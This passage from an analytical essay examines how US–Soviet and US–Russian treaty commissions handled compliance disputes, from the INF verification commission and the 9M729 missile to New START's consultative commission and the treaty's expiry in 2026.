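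The commission's main product was a second memorandum, dated 21 December 1989, with six annexes on how to carry out the inspections. It covered notices, equipment, and the housing, feeding and transport of inspectors. Many of its rules dealt with problems that had come up at the factory gates. Inspectors reported these problems to their governments, which negotiated the rules in Geneva.

### The X-ray machine at Votkinsk

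American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, and Soviet inspectors outside one at Magna, Utah. The Votkinsk factory had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, but their second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres, according to the Federation of American Scientists. To tell the missiles apart inside their containers, the Americans brought in a large X-ray machine called CargoScan.

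In February 1990 the Americans declared the machine ready, but the Soviets disagreed. They had questions about safety, the storage of magnetic tapes and how the two sides would operate the machine together. They also wanted to be sure that it photographed only as much of the missile as it needed to establish the dimensions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990). Justin Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, recalls in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* that the Soviets worried about what X-rays might do to the missile's solid fuel.

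On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the factory, and the Soviets refused to let the Americans scan it. Both sides agreed to keep it in a building in the American compound while their governments talked. On 9 March the Soviets stopped waiting. At the American commander's request they opened the container, and the inspectors saw what appeared to be a three-stage SS-25. The railcar then left unscanned, and two more followed. Secretary of State Baker protested to Shevardnadze.

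The two governments sent experts to Votkinsk. George Look, who represented the US defence secretary on the commission, led the Americans. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, the experts agreed in five days on changes that met the Soviet concerns and kept the machine effective. By the end of March the Americans were scanning missiles. Lifflander writes that they classed the episode as an "ambiguity", not a violation.

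The dispute was settled outside the commission's sessions, but the commission contributed an expert who knew the subject and the memorandum of three months earlier, which gave both sides a text to base their arguments on. The dispute was also fairly easy to settle. The Soviets accepted that the Americans could scan the containers and objected only to the method. Late deliveries were costing the factory money, and by Lifflander's account it already owed $27,000 in fines. Both governments also wanted to finish START I that year.

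Another dispute from the same month was harder to settle because no technical adjustment could resolve it. East Germany turned out to have 24 Soviet SS-23s, a type of missile the treaty banned. The Soviets said they had handed the missiles over before the treaty took effect and no longer owned them. American officials were dissatisfied with this answer.

### Thirteen years without a meeting

Both countries finished destroying the missiles banned by the INF Treaty in 1991, but the inspections continued. The Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed* reports that on 14 December 2000, at the commission's 26th session, the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan signed an agreement on ending the inspections. They stopped on 31 May 2001, which left the commission without most of its work.

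Accounts differ on when the commission last met before the long gap. *New US sanctions likely to derail SVC's meeting on INF Treaty* (2017), from the Russian news agency TASS, gives 2000. *U.S. to Press Russia on INF Dispute* (Reif, 2016) and *INF Special Verification Commission Session Held This Week* (Tabirian, 2016) give 2003. The session numbering supports 2003. The December 2000 session was the 26th and the November 2016 session was the 30th, so there must have been three in between.

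Russia still had complaints, so a shortage of business does not fully explain the gap. In 2000 it repeatedly protested about an American target missile. Mikhail Ulyanov, the Russian foreign ministry's head of arms control, said in 2016 that his government had been waiting since 2001 for a satisfactory answer about targets and armed drones. He accused the United States of curtailing the commission's work, according to Sputnik's *Russia Welcomes US Offer to Hold Special INF Treaty Commission in November* (2016). But either side could call a session, and Russia apparently never used that right. Russia may not have cared much about its complaints until it needed to answer an American complaint with one of its own.

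### How the Americans came to suspect the missile

The treaty, whose ban began at a range of 500 kilometres, did not cover missiles for ships or aircraft. It even let a government test those on land, as long as it fired them from a fixed launcher used only for tests. Daniel Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, explained in November 2018 how Russia had exploited this exemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* summarises his account:

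1. Russia fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to a distance "well over" 500 kilometres, which would have been legal for a ship's missile.
2. It fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres, which would have been legal for a short-range one.

Together the tests gave Russia a missile that could fly more than 500 kilometres when launched from a vehicle. The treaty applied to whole types, so if one 9M729 was illegal, all of them were, and so were all launchers of the type that fired them.

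The tests began in 2008. American officials told Congress of their concerns in late 2011, raised them with Russia in May 2013 and briefed NATO allies in January 2014. Two senators asked whether the Obama administration had kept quiet to protect New START, which the Senate had approved in 2010. Rose Gottemoeller testified that the United States had not known until later in the test series that the missile was ground-launched. Her testimony fits the pattern Coats described and explains the first few years of delay, but not why the administration waited until 2013 to ask Russia after telling Congress in 2011.

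The range of a cruise missile is also hard to prove. The treaty defined it as the farthest the missile could fly, in its standard design, before it ran out of fuel. The Congressional Research Service notes that one test flight is unlikely to reveal that distance, because a cruise missile can turn or stop short, and that analysts may also need estimates of its weight and fuel.

The INF Treaty defined a new ballistic missile's range as the longest distance it had flown in a test. This rule was easier to apply but also easier to evade. In May 2012 Russia flew its new RS-26 about 5,800 kilometres, which legally made it an intercontinental missile, and then twice flew it only 2,050 kilometres. Some American analysts called the RS-26 a violation, but the US government did not.

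### From private talks to the thirtieth session

The State Department's yearly compliance report announced in July 2014 that Russia had violated the treaty. Obama wrote to Putin proposing talks, and Gottemoeller led a delegation to Moscow that September. *No Progress Made in INF Talks With Russia* (Jacobson, 2014) reports that the two sides reaffirmed their commitment to the treaty but made no progress. Experts from both sides met again in April 2015.

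Russia denied that the missile existed and complained that the Americans offered no proof. The U.S. State Department's *Russia's Violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) lists what the Americans had told the Russians, including the coordinates of the tests, the companies that made the missile and the Russian name for the launcher's chassis. If the list is accurate, Russia knew which missile they meant. But the Americans kept most of these details from the public for years. The Arms Control Association's *Next Steps on U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute* (2016) argued that this secrecy made Russia's denial easier and left allies less able to press Russia.

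Neither government asked for a session of the commission. Reif reports that Washington preferred direct, high-level talks. This was reasonable at first, because Moscow denied that the missile existed, and technical experts could do little until someone senior there decided to admit that it did.

The high-level talks did not bring that decision. By October 2016 American officials believed that Russia was making more missiles than it needed for tests, and the United States requested a session of the commission. Delegations from all five countries met in Geneva on 15 and 16 November. The U.S. State Department's *Special Verification Commission (INF Treaty) Held 30th Session November 15-16 in Geneva* (2016) says only that they discussed compliance. Americans had elected Donald Trump a week earlier, so Obama's delegates could promise little beyond January. In December Russia apparently moved the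 first missiles to an operational base.

In late November 2017 the Trump administration publicly identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia then admitted for the first time that the missile existed, but insisted that it could not fly 500 kilometres. Publicity had led Russia to give an account of the missile, which private talks had failed to do since 2013.

The commission met again from 12 to 14 December 2017. A few days earlier, the United States had announced economic measures against the companies that made the missile and research on an American missile of similar range. The treaty allowed such research as long as it did not include flight tests. Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, warned that new sanctions might derail the session. It went ahead, and the delegations agreed that the treaty still mattered, but Russia did not change its account.

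On 20 October 2018 Trump said the United States would leave the treaty. He cited Russia's violation and China, which had never been a party and was building missiles the treaty banned. On 4 December his administration declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to return to compliance.

### Russia's counter-charges

Russia had three charges of its own. The Pentagon's compliance reviewers found all three American programmes legal.

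Russia's oldest complaint was about targets for missile-defence tests. One of them, the Hera, consisted of the two upper stages of a retired Minuteman II and flew about 1,000 kilometres. Russia said it was effectively an intermediate-range missile. The United States replied that the treaty covered only missiles meant to deliver weapons, and that the Hera was a research booster. The treaty's wording supports the American position, but Russia could reasonably worry that work on such targets would preserve the skills needed to build intermediate-range missiles.

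Russia had a better textual argument about armed drones. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and an armed drone fits that description. The Americans reasonably answered that a drone is an aircraft that, unlike a cruise missile, returns to base and flies again, but the treaty's definition does not make that distinction.

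Russia's most serious charge concerned Aegis Ashore, a missile-defence system that the United States had installed in Romania and was building in Poland. It fires interceptors from the Mk-41, a set of vertical launch tubes. American warships use the Mk-41 for both interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles, so Russia argued that the tubes in Romania were illegal launchers. The United States replied that the land version lacked the software and other equipment needed to fire a Tomahawk. Russia could not check this from outside. According to a timeline by NTI (2019), Russia made the charge on 28 July 2014, just as the United States published its own finding. Russia's doubt was fair, even though the timing looks like retaliation.

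All three charges suited a technical commission. Kristensen, Meier and colleagues (2017), in *Preserving the INF Treaty*, suggested a fix for each:

- For targets, the two sides could agree on wording that separated them from banned missiles, limit their number and keep them at production and test sites.
- For drones, they could clarify the treaty's definitions.
- For Aegis Ashore, the Americans could give the land-based launchers a visible difference from those on ships, or let Russian inspectors choose one or two tubes to open. Visits would need the consent of Romania, Poland and NATO.

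The START I commission had solved similar problems with measured covers and a red box. A deal was most likely on drones, because Russia was developing its own and would benefit from a clear rule.

### The offer to exhibit the missile

Kristensen and his colleagues proposed that Russia exhibit the 9M729 and its launcher to American experts, under procedures agreed in the commission, and explain how far the missile could fly. If this satisfied the Americans, the matter would end. If the range exceeded 500 kilometres, Russia would have to destroy every 9M729 missile and launcher. A commentary in The Moscow Times (2018) also urged Russia to prove its claim through the commission. The Americans could not demand an exhibition because they no longer had inspection rights.

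Russia took up the idea when the treaty was close to collapse. On 19 December 2018 it still refused to let the Americans inspect the missile, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile* (2018). In Geneva on 15 January 2019, its diplomats offered to display the missile if the United States showed that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans rejected the offer. Andrea Thompson, the under secretary of state for arms control, said an inspection would not let them "confirm the distance that missile can travel", and that Russia had to destroy the system.

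Eight days later Russia showed the missile's container to foreign military attachés and journalists. Russia said the 9M729 was slightly longer than the permitted 9M728 missile because it had a bigger warhead and guidance system, and that the extra length did not add range. No American or NATO officials came.

Thompson was right about that kind of display, because a longer missile may hold a bigger warhead or more fuel, and nobody can tell which from the container. Ryabkov's evidence had a similar weakness. He said Russia had fired the missile to its maximum range in September 2017 and that it had covered less than 480 kilometres, but such a flight would not rule out a longer range.

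Experts could have learned more by opening the missile, measuring its fuel tank and studying its engine. But Russia would have chosen which missile to open, and could have prepared one with a smaller tank. If the Americans were right about the earlier long flights, the whole type was illegal, and finding nothing wrong with one missile would only have helped Russia keep the rest.

This was a sound reason to refuse the display as a settlement, but a weaker one to refuse it as a first step. The Americans could have asked for a full technical examination and for records of the tests whose coordinates they already had. A Russian refusal would have revealed that the offer was only for show. But by then Trump had said he was leaving the treaty, and Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that talks in Beijing at the end of January also failed. Both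 countries suspended the treaty on 2 February, and it ended on 2 August.

### Whether earlier sessions would have helped

Several arms control groups thought the two governments had turned to the commission too late. The Arms Control Association had long urged them to use it. An article by the European Leadership Network called it "unfortunate" that neither government did so when the dispute became public in 2014, because the commission allowed inspections with close access to hardware. By 2014, however, the commission could provide that access only if Russia agreed.

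Timing is the best argument for their view. Until December 2016 Russia was only testing the missile, and it is easier to stop a test programme than to withdraw deployed missiles. The site in Romania opened only in May 2016, so an earlier bargain might also have included changes to its launchers.

Stronger evidence suggests that a commission session would not have resolved the dispute. American and Russian experts met outside the commission in 2014 and 2015, and the Russians denied everything. They could have done the same in a session. Russia also had long-standing reasons for wanting such a missile. In 2007 its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told US defence secretary Robert Gates that Russia wanted to leave the treaty to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. Putin threatened to leave the same year over American plans for missile defences in Europe. The tests started a year later, and Coats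 said Russia had designed them to disguise what the missile could do. Gorbachev had given up the Krasnoyarsk radar to get a new treaty, but nobody offered Russia anything comparable for giving up the 9M729.

Regular meetings might have helped more than an earlier emergency session. If the delegations had kept meeting after 2003, the Americans could have routinely asked about an odd test before they were sure enough to accuse anyone. Russia might well have lied, but a specific lie would have given American analysts a claim to check, as the Soviet story about tracking spacecraft did in 1983. Instead, Russia gave no account of the missile until nine years after the first tests, when it was already in service.

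## The New START commission, 2011 to 2026

The INF commission went thirteen years without a session because neither side asked for one. New START required its commission to meet at least twice a year and set a deadline for holding any session that either side requested. For about ten years the two governments used the commission steadily and with little publicity. In November 2022, Russia called off a session and refused to set a new date, and the United States treated the refusal itself as a breach of the treaty.

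### The charter

The two countries signed New START on 8 April 2010. The US Senate approved it that December by 71 votes to 26, and it took effect on 5 February 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017). Article XII of the treaty created the Bilateral Consultative Commission in a single sentence and left its powers to Part Six of an attached Protocol. A State Department fact sheet, the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010), summarises what the commission could do:

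- resolve questions about compliance;
- agree on measures to improve the treaty's "viability and effectiveness";
- resolve whether the treaty applied to a new kind of strategic weapon;
- discuss the exchange of missile test data every year;
- change the Protocol, if the change did not affect substantive rights or obligations;
- discuss anything else that either side raised.

Most of these powers came from START I. The governments could also negotiate amendments to the treaty in the commission, but the Senate would have to approve them. The fact sheet emphasized the need for Senate approval, which is understandable after the long argument over the ABM texts of 1997.

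The commission was to meet in Geneva unless the parties agreed otherwise. Each session had to take place within 45 days of the date one side proposed for it. As under START I, its work was confidential but its written agreements were not, unless the parties decided otherwise.

Under Article VII, each government could publish data about its own forces, but it needed the other's agreement to publish what it had learned about the other's forces through the treaty, apart from overall totals. Neither could publish site coordinates, site diagrams or the identifying marks of individual weapons unless both agreed. An American official therefore could not use the detailed Russian data to prove a charge against Russia in public without Russian consent.

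Two other articles drew on old disputes. Article VIII required a government that realised its own actions might look ambiguous to address the ambiguity, for example by explaining the actions in advance. This put some of the burden on the side that knew the facts. Article X banned concealment that impeded verification and dropped the word "deliberate", which had weakened the 1972 version of the ban. But it exempted shelters that protected weapons from the weather, so the American shelters over Minuteman silos would have been legal.

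### Routine business

The commission's first session, in 2011, lasted 12 days and dealt with technical issues, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By February 2012, US commissioner John Ordway and Russian commissioner Vladimir Leontyev (Bilateral Consultative Commission, 2012) were signing agreements.

Several of these concerned telemetry. In the 1980s the United States had accused the Soviet Union of encrypting almost all the signals from its ballistic missile tests. Article IX of New START instead required the two countries to exchange recordings from an equal number of launches, and the commission set the number each year. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* (2012) set it at one launch each. The commissioners signed the same decision every year until at least 2019.

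A recording is of little use without a machine to play it and an explanation of what the signals mean. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012) therefore required each side to demonstrate its playback equipment, using a real recording or a realistic one, and to explain the coding well enough for the other side to recover the original signals.

A second agreement, signed the same day, specified which part of the flight the recording had to cover, normally from first-stage ignition to the command that separated the mechanism for releasing the warheads. The other side could study how the missile flew, but the recording stopped before the warheads came off.

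In September 2012 a third agreement let each government buy the other's playback machine. The Americans could order one from a research centre in St Petersburg, and the Russians from a company in Silver Spring, Maryland, with a keyboard, a mouse and two cables included.

It probably helped that neither side needed the recordings to check the treaty's limits. START I had used throw-weight to decide how many warheads to attribute to some missiles, but New START counted the warheads actually on each missile. The exchange was a modest gesture of openness, and neither side risked proving a charge against itself, as the Soviets might have done by sharing data on the SS-25.

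Other agreements dealt with inspections and reporting:

- In 2012 the commission let inspectors bring equipment to check whether anyone had tampered with the containers that held their radiation detectors. Both countries had to be able to buy the equipment commercially.
- In 2014 it carried over the START I method of measuring the cover on the Trident II missile.
- In April 2017 it updated the list of American radiation detectors. Inspectors had to remove any detector that could measure anything besides neutrons, presumably because other readings might reveal more about a warhead.
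- In October 2017 it changed a reporting period so that both sides would give figures for 5 February 2018, the day the treaty's limits took effect.

The commission made the last two changes under its power to alter the Protocol, so neither government had to go back to its legislature.

By 1 February 2023 the commission had met 19 times. The two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an American Society of International Law article. On its normal schedule of two meetings a year, the commission would have met 24 times in twelve years. It probably fell short because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

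The inspections are better evidence of how the treaty was working. Each side could make 18 a year, which comes to 324 between them over nine years. Both countries had used nearly every inspection they were allowed when inspections stopped in March 2020, just over nine years after the treaty took effect.

### Ninety-seven launchers and bombers

Russia's main complaint was about how the United States had met the treaty's limits. A country over the limits could destroy launchers or bombers, or convert them so that they could no longer deliver nuclear weapons. The United States converted 56 Trident missile launchers on its submarines and 41 B-52H bombers, and stopped counting them. Russia maintained for years that it could not confirm the conversions and that the United States had not made them as the treaty required (Bugos, 2023, *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*). The underlying question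 was whether the United States could restore the launchers and bombers for nuclear use. Russia had made a similar complaint about B-1 bombers under START I.

The numbers mattered because the United States was exactly at one of the limits. The table combines the totals in the American Society of International Law article with the treaty's counting rules. The last column shows what the American totals would have been if none of the 97 conversions counted, assuming that the 56 submarine launchers were empty and all 41 bombers were in service.

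| What the treaty counted | Limit | Russia, 1 September 2022 | United States, 1 March 2023 | United States with the 97 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 540 | 662 | 703 |
| Warheads on them | 1,550 | 1,549 | 1,419 | 1,460 |
| All launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 759 | 800 | 897 |

By Russia's count, the United States was 97 over the third limit and possibly three over the first. Unlike the START I disputes over covers and shelters, this charge concerned the treaty's central purpose. The military danger was smaller than one might think from the figure of 97, because the American warhead total would have stayed under its limit even with the bombers included. But the United States could have added missiles later if it had restored the submarine launchers.

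The State Department replied that it had held exhibitions of the converted launchers and bombers and that Russia could examine them as the treaty allowed. Article XI required a country to exhibit the first converted item of each type and allowed the other side's inspectors to check later that further items had been converted.

On these visits, Russian inspectors could see what American crews had done to a launcher or bomber, but they also had to judge how hard the changes would be to undo. The Standing Consultative Commission's 1974 test, based on how long an old silo would take to restore, suited a silo that its owner was giving up. The United States wanted to keep flying the B-52s with conventional weapons, so it could not take them apart, and there would always be some doubt about whether they could still carry nuclear weapons.

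Neither government had a strong reason to settle. If the United States had accepted the complaint, it would have had to alter the 97 items again or remove others from its forces. Russia was below all three limits and lost little by keeping the complaint open. It also gained a grievance to set against American ones, as Buchheim had noticed the Soviets liked to have in the 1970s. Because the commission's work was confidential, outsiders can't tell what technical fixes the two sides discussed or how close they came to agreeing.

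Russia treated the matter as tolerable at the time. In 2021, with the complaint still unresolved, it agreed to extend New START for five years, the longest extension the treaty allowed.

### From the pandemic to Cairo

The two countries agreed to halt inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. From mid-2021 they discussed how to resume inspections but could not agree. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States responded with sanctions and travel restrictions and paused a wider dialogue with Russia on nuclear stability. This left the commission as one of the few places where the two sides could still discuss their nuclear weapons.

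In June the United States decided not to renew the pause in inspections, and on 8 August it told Russia that it intended to carry out an inspection. Russia responded within a day by "temporarily exempting" all its facilities from inspection. It argued that American visa and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States, so inspections would favour the Americans. The United States answered that Russian inspectors had visas, usable routes for their aircraft, and the option of commercial flights.

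Russia relied on a clause in the Protocol that allowed temporary exemptions. According to the State Department, the clause was for particular conditions at particular facilities, and Russia had named none. The State Department's reading seems better, because otherwise a government could exempt every site at once for as long as it liked, and the other side could inspect only when that government chose to allow it.

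Russia's complaint about travel could still have been partly true, and it was the kind of practical problem that the commissions had often solved. The two sides arranged to discuss it in Cairo in late November 2022, at what would have been the commission's first session in a year. Russia called off the session one day before it was due to start, according to Bugos (2023) in *Russia Suspends New START*, or four days before, according to the American Society of International Law article, which cites the State Department and the Russian Foreign Ministry.

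Russian officials said the decision had come from the "political level". The Foreign Ministry blamed the "extremely negative situation" in relations, for which it held Washington responsible. It did not claim that the delegates had nothing to discuss or could not travel to Egypt. The Cairo meeting was the obvious place to arrange for Russian inspectors to reach the United States, so cancelling it made Russia's stated reason for blocking inspections harder to believe.

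### Refusing to meet as a breach

The United States asked for a new date, but Russia refused, and the 45 days passed. On 31 January 2023 the State Department reported to Congress that Russia was not complying with New START, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *U.S. Says Russia Has Violated Nuclear-Arms Treaty by Blocking Inspections* (2023). The Senate had required a yearly report on the treaty when it approved ratification in 2010. In January 2023, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had also asked for a special judgment on Russian compliance, in its *New START Letter 2023* (2023).

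The report found that Russia had refused to allow inspections and had failed to convene the commission within the required time. The State Department said that nothing in the treaty excused a delay for the reasons Russia gave.

The second finding, that Russia had missed a meeting, was much easier to prove than most of the charges in earlier disputes. To show that the 9M729 could fly too far, the United States had needed secret intelligence about tests that Russia could describe differently. This time it only had to show that the deadline had passed without a meeting. Russia did not claim to have met, and the exact deadline left it little room to argue that it was merely late. The 1972 rule of two sessions a year was looser, and in 1988 the United States itself had argued that one of them was unnecessary.

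But the deadline gave the United States no way to make Russia attend a meeting. The commission was supposed to hear complaints about compliance, but it could not hear this one without Russia. The United States had to make its case in public, where Russia was least likely to concede anything.

American officials chose the milder charge of "noncompliance" over "violation". The Federation of American Scientists explains that a finding of noncompliance is serious but informal and often leaves a clear way to return to compliance, whereas a violation requires a formal determination. On 1 February a State Department spokesperson said that Russia need only allow inspections and attend a session of the commission.

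The report also found that Russia had probably stayed within the warhead limit at the end of 2022 and that its conduct did not threaten US national security. But it warned that the United States was losing the ability to check compliance. Russia had last declared 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, so two undeclared warheads would have put it over. Satellites could not have detected such an excess, though it would have had no military importance.

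Russia showed no interest in the path back to compliance. Anatoly Antonov, its ambassador in Washington, said there could be no progress on arms control unless the United States reconsidered its policy of "inflicting strategic defeat on Russia", according to the Arms Control Association. A week later the Foreign Ministry ruled out concessions on the compliance issues until Washington changed its policy toward Russia, a change no American commissioner could have offered in exchange for an inspection.

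### The suspension and the legal argument

On 21 February 2023 President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START, stressing that it was not withdrawing. He wanted the United States to stop supporting Ukraine and to bring France and Britain into arms control talks before Russia resumed participation. Russia would still observe the limits on its forces and give notice of missile launches, which a separate 1988 agreement also required, but it would not take part in inspections, data exchanges or the commission.

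The treaty had no provision for suspension. Article XIV allowed a government to withdraw on three months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, and it had to state what those events were. Russia suspended its participation instead, which took effect at once and left it free to return. Withdrawal would also have ended the limits on American forces.

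Even without a suspension provision in the treaty, general treaty law allows a state to suspend it after a material breach by the other side. Russia therefore accused the United States of such a breach, citing the 97 launchers and bombers and the restrictions that it said obstructed its inspectors. It also argued that circumstances had fundamentally changed since 2010, because American policy now aimed to undermine Russia's security, contrary to the principles in the treaty's preamble.

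The conversions were Russia's strongest ground for suspending the treaty. If the United States was 97 over a central limit, a lawyer could plausibly call that a material breach. But Russia's behaviour weakened the charge. It had extended the treaty in 2021 while making the same complaint, and on 8 February 2023, thirteen days before the suspension, it had reaffirmed its "unwavering commitment" to New START. It had also just refused to attend the commission, where it could have pursued the complaint.

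The argument from changed circumstances was weaker. The preamble included mutual trust and "indivisible security" as aims, but neither government had promised in the treaty to pursue friendly policies on other matters. And relations had collapsed largely because Russia had invaded Ukraine.

The State Department called the suspension "legally invalid". In its view the treaty still bound Russia, so each notification Russia failed to send was a further breach. In March the United States stopped giving Russia its twice-yearly data, and in June it stopped its daily notifications. It described these steps as countermeasures, which are proportionate and reversible responses intended to persuade a party in breach to comply again.

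The American countermeasures differed legally from Russia's suspension, because a countermeasure should end when the other side returns to compliance, whereas Russia had tied its suspension to the war and to the French and British arsenals. But in practice both governments were now withholding information that the treaty required. In May the United States published its totals anyway, as an act of openness, and the table above uses those figures.

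The countermeasures didn't bring Russia back. The data had some value to Russia, but hardly enough to outweigh its aims in Ukraine. Heather Williams, an analyst whom Bugos quotes, thought Russia had probably tried to use the treaty as leverage against American support for Ukraine. Another analyst, Andrey Baklitskiy, wrote that any insulation between arms control and the wider relationship "is gone". The sequence of events supports both views. The disputes over conversions and visas were real, but by 2023 solving them would not have saved the treaty.

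### Expiry and afterwards

New START ended on 5 February 2026, after its one permitted extension had run for the full five years. Keeping its limits would have required a new arrangement. Putin had offered to observe them for another year if the United States did the same. Trump did not take up the offer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The two countries then had no binding caps on their long-range nuclear forces for the first time in more than fifty years.

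American and Russian negotiators discussed the problem that week while in Abu Dhabi for talks on Ukraine. Axios reported that they had considered observing the limits informally for at least six months. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, replied that any extension would have to be formal. He also said both sides recognised the need to start arms control talks soon.

Trump called for a "new, improved and modernized Treaty" and wanted China to join, as The Week's *US, Russia restart military dialogue as treaty ends* reports. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", according to IBC World News' *U.S. Calls for New Nuclear Arms Control Treaty After Expiry of New* (2026). China refused, saying its arsenal was much smaller. It had more than 600 warheads,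 while the United States and Russia each had more than 5,000.

In July Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed Washington for the treaty's end, according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026). On 28 September Peskov said that negotiations on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" because experts would need a long time to complete them, as DeCamp reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026). Three weeks later he called the absence of any treaty framework "extremely dangerous", according to the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026).

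Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date for it and announced no arms control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* reports that Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three countries to communicate in a crisis.

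The Bilateral Consultative Commission had no authority apart from the treaty that created it, and its agreements on test data and inspections expired with the treaty. No successor appears to exist. The two militaries kept an emergency line open throughout the war in Ukraine, and on the day New START ended they agreed to resume a high-level dialogue that had stopped in 2021. American officials could use that dialogue, or an embassy, to ask about a new Russian missile, but Russia would have no deadline for answering and no agreed limit on its long-range forces.

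## What the cases share and where they differ

Between 1975 and 2026 the two governments settled some complaints within months and were still arguing about others when the treaty ended. The table compares ten disputes. Conduct counts as ambiguous if the two sides could reasonably disagree about whether it broke a rule, and as deliberate if the government responsible knew, or very probably knew, that it was breaking or evading one. The dates for the 1970s come from the State Department's 1979 report and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, and most of the later dates come from Podvig and Woolf.

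| Dispute | Detection to raising | Raising to outcome | Outcome | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch-control silos | 1 to 2 years | 2 years | Explanation accepted | Ambiguous |
| SA-5 radar | 1 to 2 years | Short, exact time not public | Activity stopped | Ambiguous |
| SS-19 missile | Nearly 2 years | 4 years | Missile allowed under SALT II | Deliberate, but broke no agreed rule |
| 41 late launchers | Months at most; the Soviets spoke first | Months | Backlog cleared | Admitted breach, blamed on technical problems |
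| Minuteman shelters (Soviet complaint) | Up to 3 years | More than 2 years | Shelters removed | Ambiguous |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Months | 6 years | Soviet promise to dismantle it | Deliberate |
| Coded missile-test signals | Unclear | None by 1986 | United States stopped observing SALT II | Deliberate coding under an ambiguous rule |
| RS-24 missile | Never raised as a complaint | Months from first test to agreement | Accepted, with a red box | Deliberate |
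| 9M729 missile | 5 years from first test | 6 years | Treaty ended | Deliberate, by the US account |
| Converted US launchers and bombers (Russian complaint) | Not public | None by 2026 | Treaty expired | Ambiguous |

Seven of the ten cases ended in a way both governments could accept. Graybeal wanted questions raised as soon as the facts were straight, but raising them early did not ensure a quick settlement. The United States complained about the Krasnoyarsk radar within months, then waited six years for the Soviets to give way. It took more than a year to complain about the SA-5 radar activity, which stopped soon afterwards.

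### Ambiguity and cost

A complaint should be easier to settle if the conduct was ambiguous or easy to stop. Soviet use of the SA-5 radar during missile tests was both. The Soviets could say they had never broken the rule, and they only had to stop using the radar during the tests.

Ambiguity seems to have mattered less than what a side had to give up to comply. Nobody disputed that the Soviets were late in scrapping the 41 launchers, but they were scrapping them anyway and had little reason to resist. The case of the converted American launchers and bombers was more ambiguous, and that dispute outlasted the treaty.

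Ease did not guarantee cooperation either. In 2022 Russia could have attended a meeting in Cairo without giving up any weapons, but it refused for political reasons. The Krasnoyarsk radar was a clear violation and expensive to correct, yet the Soviets eventually gave it up.

A minor breach can also alarm the other side more than a major one. Everard quotes two analysts, Lowenthal and Wit, who argue that a government might rationally break a treaty for a large military advantage, but that risking the treaty for a small advantage raises worries about its intentions. This helps explain why the United States pressed so hard over Krasnoyarsk, although many of its own experts doubted the radar's military value.

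### Whether both sides still wanted the treaty

Podvig and Woolf conclude that the most important factor is whether the parties are committed to arms control as a way of dealing with their security problems. Their best example is the Krasnoyarsk radar, which the Soviets gave up to get START. In the RS-24 case, the United States valued the treaty enough to overlook a probable violation.

The dispute over converted launchers and bombers fits this pattern less well. Both governments wanted New START enough to extend it for five years in 2021, but they left the dispute unresolved. Governments that want to keep a treaty may settle a complaint or decide to tolerate it.

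The explanation can also become circular. Both governments said throughout the 9M729 dispute that they were committed to the INF Treaty. If their failure to settle is the only evidence that they were not, no case could count against the explanation. It needs evidence from before the outcome, and this dispute has some. In 2007, a year before the first test, Russia's defence minister told his American counterpart that Russia wanted to leave the treaty.

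### Whether the exchange stayed private

The argument for privacy is that a government can back down more easily when the dispute isn't public. Alexei Arbatov, a Soviet arms control specialist whom Everard quotes, thought that misunderstandings were unavoidable in such complicated treaties and that publicity would turn them into lasting political conflicts. The Minuteman shelters fit his view, since the United States made them smaller and later removed them while maintaining that it had never broken the agreement.

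The 9M729 missile does not fit the pattern, because American officials raised it privately in 2013 and Russia denied that it existed. The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar does not fit either, because it was public almost from the start.

Podvig and Woolf credit publicity with helping to settle the Krasnoyarsk case. They argue that the 1987 visit by members of Congress provided a public technical review, and that the evidence was eventually strong enough to make the Soviets admit the violation. But the Americans had known the radar's position and direction since 1983, so new evidence does not explain why the Soviets waited until 1989 to admit it.

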